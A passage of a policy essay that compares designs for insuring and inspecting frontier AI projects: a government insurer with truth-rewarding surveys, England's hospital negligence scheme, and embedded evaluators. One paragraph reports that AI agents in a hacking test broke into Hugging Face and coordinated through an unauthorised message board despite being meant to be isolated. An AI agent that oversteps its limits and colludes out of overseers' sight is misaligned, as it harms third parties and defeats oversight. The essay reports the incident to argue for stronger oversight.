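### A government insurer that charges by risk

The state could also do the insurer's job itself. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a compulsory government programme for losses too large for any private insurer. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would indemnify it against disaster. Trout preferred this to government backing for private insurers because the fee would act on the developer directly. The government could not pay for an accident that threatened human survival either, so the fee for that risk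 would work only as a tax.

The main difficulty is setting the fee. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, but Trout doubts that it could work out how likely they are without knowing what the developers know. Inspecting every developer would be expensive, so he would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them in a way that rewards honesty.

#### How the survey would work

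The payment method is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of people who gave the answer divided by the average share that respondents predicted.

For example, the survey might ask whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster within five years. If 40 percent answer yes and the group had predicted 25 percent, a yes answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and a no answer scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. Someone who believes the risk is that high will therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, and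 so expect to earn the most by answering yes. This works only if respondents believe that most of the others are answering honestly.

Developers would have a reason to lie, since a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the payments for honesty much larger, or calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer. Most respondents would be independent experts. The government would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and stop participants from running their own polls just before the survey.

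The method is attractive for classified work because a developer could tell the government how dangerous it thinks its model is without revealing how the model works. This would expose fewer secrets than an inspection.

But the survey can only combine what the respondents already know. If a project is secret, independent experts know little about its precautions, and the insiders who do know have a stake in the answer. There is also no count of past disasters to check the group's answer against. Trout acknowledges that this method and his method for funding research both need more testing.

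He also recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. This resembles the flaw he criticises in the old nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a reactor's power. A fee based only on compute would reward developers for training smaller models, but not for guarding them better. For the fee to reward care, the survey would need separate questions about each developer.

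Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government raises each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government adds $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The matching money therefore goes to research that several companies support, and there would be none if a single national project had absorbed the other developers.

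A government-funded project would probably bill its fee to the government, but the fee could still be useful. If the agency that wanted the system built had to pay the fee from its own budget, its managers would see a yearly price for the danger they were creating, which they never see under DOE's indemnity. The fee would only move money within the government, but a manager deciding whether to postpone a safety test would still notice it.

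#### Charging English hospitals for risk

England has tried something like this with its public hospitals. The Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts pays the damages and legal costs when patients sue NHS trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals. NHS Resolution, called the NHS Litigation Authority until 2017, runs the scheme. Membership is voluntary, but all 234 trusts belonged and paid a yearly contribution, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the costs of clinical negligence in trusts* (2017).

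The agency based each contribution on the hospital's staff and the number of babies it delivered, then adjusted it by up to 10 percent either way for the hospital's record of claims, according to *Finance explained*, from HFMA, an association of health service finance staff. It also sent assessors to check hospitals against standards for managing risk. A hospital that passed got a discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent for the next two years, depending on the level it reached, as Medical Xpress (2008) reported. The average contribution was £1.7 million, so the top level was worth about £510,000 a year. The assessment could therefore lower a hospital's contribution by up to three times as much as a good claims record could.

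There is some evidence that the discounts did good. *The Impact of Risk Management Standards on Patient Safety* (Fenn, Gray and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals that improved their standards between 2001 and 2008 tended to have fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Good management might explain both the better standards and the fewer infections, but the researchers tested for this and found no sign of it at the higher levels. The tests could have missed it, and MRSA is only one of the ways a hospital can harm a patient. The study is still better evidence than anyone has produced for the effect of nuclear insurers' inspections.

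The lowest level seems to have been too easy. The insurance broker Marsh, which reviewed the agency for the Department of Health, recommended ending the discount for that level, adding at least one higher level and assessing hospitals more often. The agency abandoned the assessments instead. It carried out the last one in March 2014 and gave the discounts for one more year, according to the NHS Litigation Authority's *Report and accounts 2013/14* (2014). After that, hospitals with fewer and cheaper claims would pay less.

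The agency said the standards had improved how hospitals managed risk. But HFMA's *CNST to improve link to claims* reports that official reviews had since raised serious concerns about the quality of care, and that the agency wanted to judge hospitals by outcomes instead. This problem is common when inspectors check documents and procedures, because a hospital can have good procedures on paper and still treat patients badly.

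Claims were a poor measure of outcomes. The National Audit Office found that fewer than 4 percent of people who suffer a harmful incident make a claim. People aged 65 and over suffered 53 percent of the reported incidents but made only 23 percent of the claims. After adjusting for the number of patients, the auditors found no significant link between the incidents a hospital reported and the claims against it. The yearly number of claims had doubled in a decade while most measures of safety held steady or improved. The auditors connected the rise largely with changes in how patients pay their lawyers.

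Claims also arrive late. The hospitals' contributions each year cover the payments due that year, not the harm done in it. NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) put the eventual cost of that year's incidents at £13.3 billion, more than four times what the agency had expected to spend on claims in 2020–21. By the 2017/18 pricing round, the agency was planning to change its pricing method again, relying less on past claims and more on signs of recent improvement, starting with maternity care, according to HFMA's *CNST safety incentive*.

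The English scheme shows that a government insurer can send assessors and base its charges on what they find, at least for hospitals, which have many patients and similar problems. An AGI insurer could not copy the scheme's later version, because a project might have no claims before its first disaster. It would have to rely on standards and would be tempted to reward good paperwork.

It would also have to decide who pays when a project gets a bad rating. All 14 hospital trusts that spent at least 4 percent of their income on contributions in 2015–16 were in deficit. The auditors did not show that the contributions caused the deficits, but a higher charge on a public hospital leaves less for patients. A surcharge on an AGI project's budget could similarly lead it to cut safety staff. It would be safer to take the money from the contractor's profit and charge the agency's budget separately.

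The government insurer's independence would depend on which department ran it. If the department that wanted the AGI system also set the fee, it would be under pressure to keep it low. Trout suggests the Department of Homeland Security as an example of an agency that could estimate the damage. The Treasury is another possibility, since it has to find the money after a disaster and doesn't run AI projects.

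### Inspectors without insurance

The government could rely on inspectors without any pricing. DOE already does this at its own sites, with the difficulties described earlier. Kierans and colleagues recommend that AI follow the example of aircraft software. Its developers follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires them to document the software throughout its life so that American and European aviation authorities can audit it. The auditors pay nothing after a crash, but a company that fails to comply faces legal consequences.

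Outside evaluators of AI developers have mostly worked on weaker terms. Kierans and colleagues describe them as contractors that companies hire to test final products, which leaves out the earlier stages of development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in the companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported.

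Embedded evaluators would have good access because they could see internal models and daily practice. But a company that admits them under a voluntary pledge can also remove them, and it would have the most reason to do so when their reports were most useful.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 has a similar weakness. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and President Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If each company picks its own auditor, it can also replace one that is too strict.

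In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The inquiries that followed show what outsiders can find when they have access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26. It found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that many of them had joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published their own reports the same day.

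METR's account came out about six weeks after the event, much faster than DOE's enforcement staff managed in the MCS case. It also covers a failure that an insurer testing finished products would have missed, because it happened during the developer's own testing. But the inquiries began only after the harm, and they presumably depended on records that OpenAI held and chose to share. Evaluators who were already inside might have noticed the message board earlier, though they might not have had the power to stop the test.

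An indemnity might make such inquiries easier by reducing the fear of lawsuits, which is often why people avoid putting findings in writing after a cyberattack. The operator would still worry about fines, its reputation and losing the contract, so the government should reduce penalties for problems that the operator reports itself, as DOE does.

#### Who would control access?

The government could use the indemnity to get what the voluntary pledges lack. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and that limits on liability could persuade companies to adopt strict standards. An AGI project's contract could indemnify new work only while inspectors had access to the models, records and staff. That access would have to start during development, not at release. Kierans and colleagues also want developers to record the trade-offs they make between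 risk and other goals, with their reasons. Inspectors could then question a decision while there was still time to change it.

The operator could no longer withdraw the inspectors' access without losing its cover, but the agency that commissioned the work could still block it. The agency might declare that the inspectors had no need to see a particular model, or delay their security clearances. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is legally independent of DOE but has still struggled to obtain schedules and unredacted reports. In a classified project, whoever issues the clearances effectively decides who can inspect. Congress could reduce this problem by having another agency clear the inspectors and by requiring the project to tell Congress whenever it refused an inspector access.

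These inspectors would still lose no money in an accident, and they would need some way to penalize the operator. The most direct would be the power to pause a training run until a senior official overruled them in writing. A milder one would be to make part of the operator's profit depend on their findings, as DOE does with its contractors' fees. If they had neither power, the operator could ignore their findings.

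### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that the contract bars reimbursement of surcharges. Otherwise, pricing would have little effect on the operator in any design that uses it.

| Question | First-loss insurer | Developers' mutual | Government insurer | Inspectors without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lose money in an accident? | Yes, up to the size of its layer | Yes, every member pays | The government does, but its officials do not | No |
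| Is it independent? | Yes, of the operator and the agency | Of the agency, but not of its members | Of the operator, and of the agency if it sits in another department | Only if neither the operator nor the agency can dismiss it |
| Can it get in? | If the contract requires it | Among members, but a national project could refuse | Yes, if the law says so, though a survey needs little entry | Only while whoever grants access allows it |
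| Can it impose a cost? | Yes, by surcharge or suspension | Yes, by premium and pressure from peers | Yes, through the fee | Only if the contract gives its findings force |
| Does it understand the technology? | It would have to hire experts | Yes, with engineers on loan | Partly, through surveys and assessors | Yes, if it employs specialists |
| Can it cope with classified work? | Yes, but with little reinsurance | Poorly, because rivals would need clearances | Yes | Yes, if the project does not control the clearances |

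The mutual has the most knowledgeable owners but would be the hardest to adapt to a single secret project. The other designs could work together. Cleared inspectors could examine the project and give a private insurer only a grade, much as Trout's survey would let developers reveal a risk without revealing the secret behind it. The insurer could base its surcharge on that grade, so the operator would face both inspectors with access and an insurer with money at stake. But the insurer would have to trust inspectors whose work it could not check, and it would probably charge more to cover that uncertainty.
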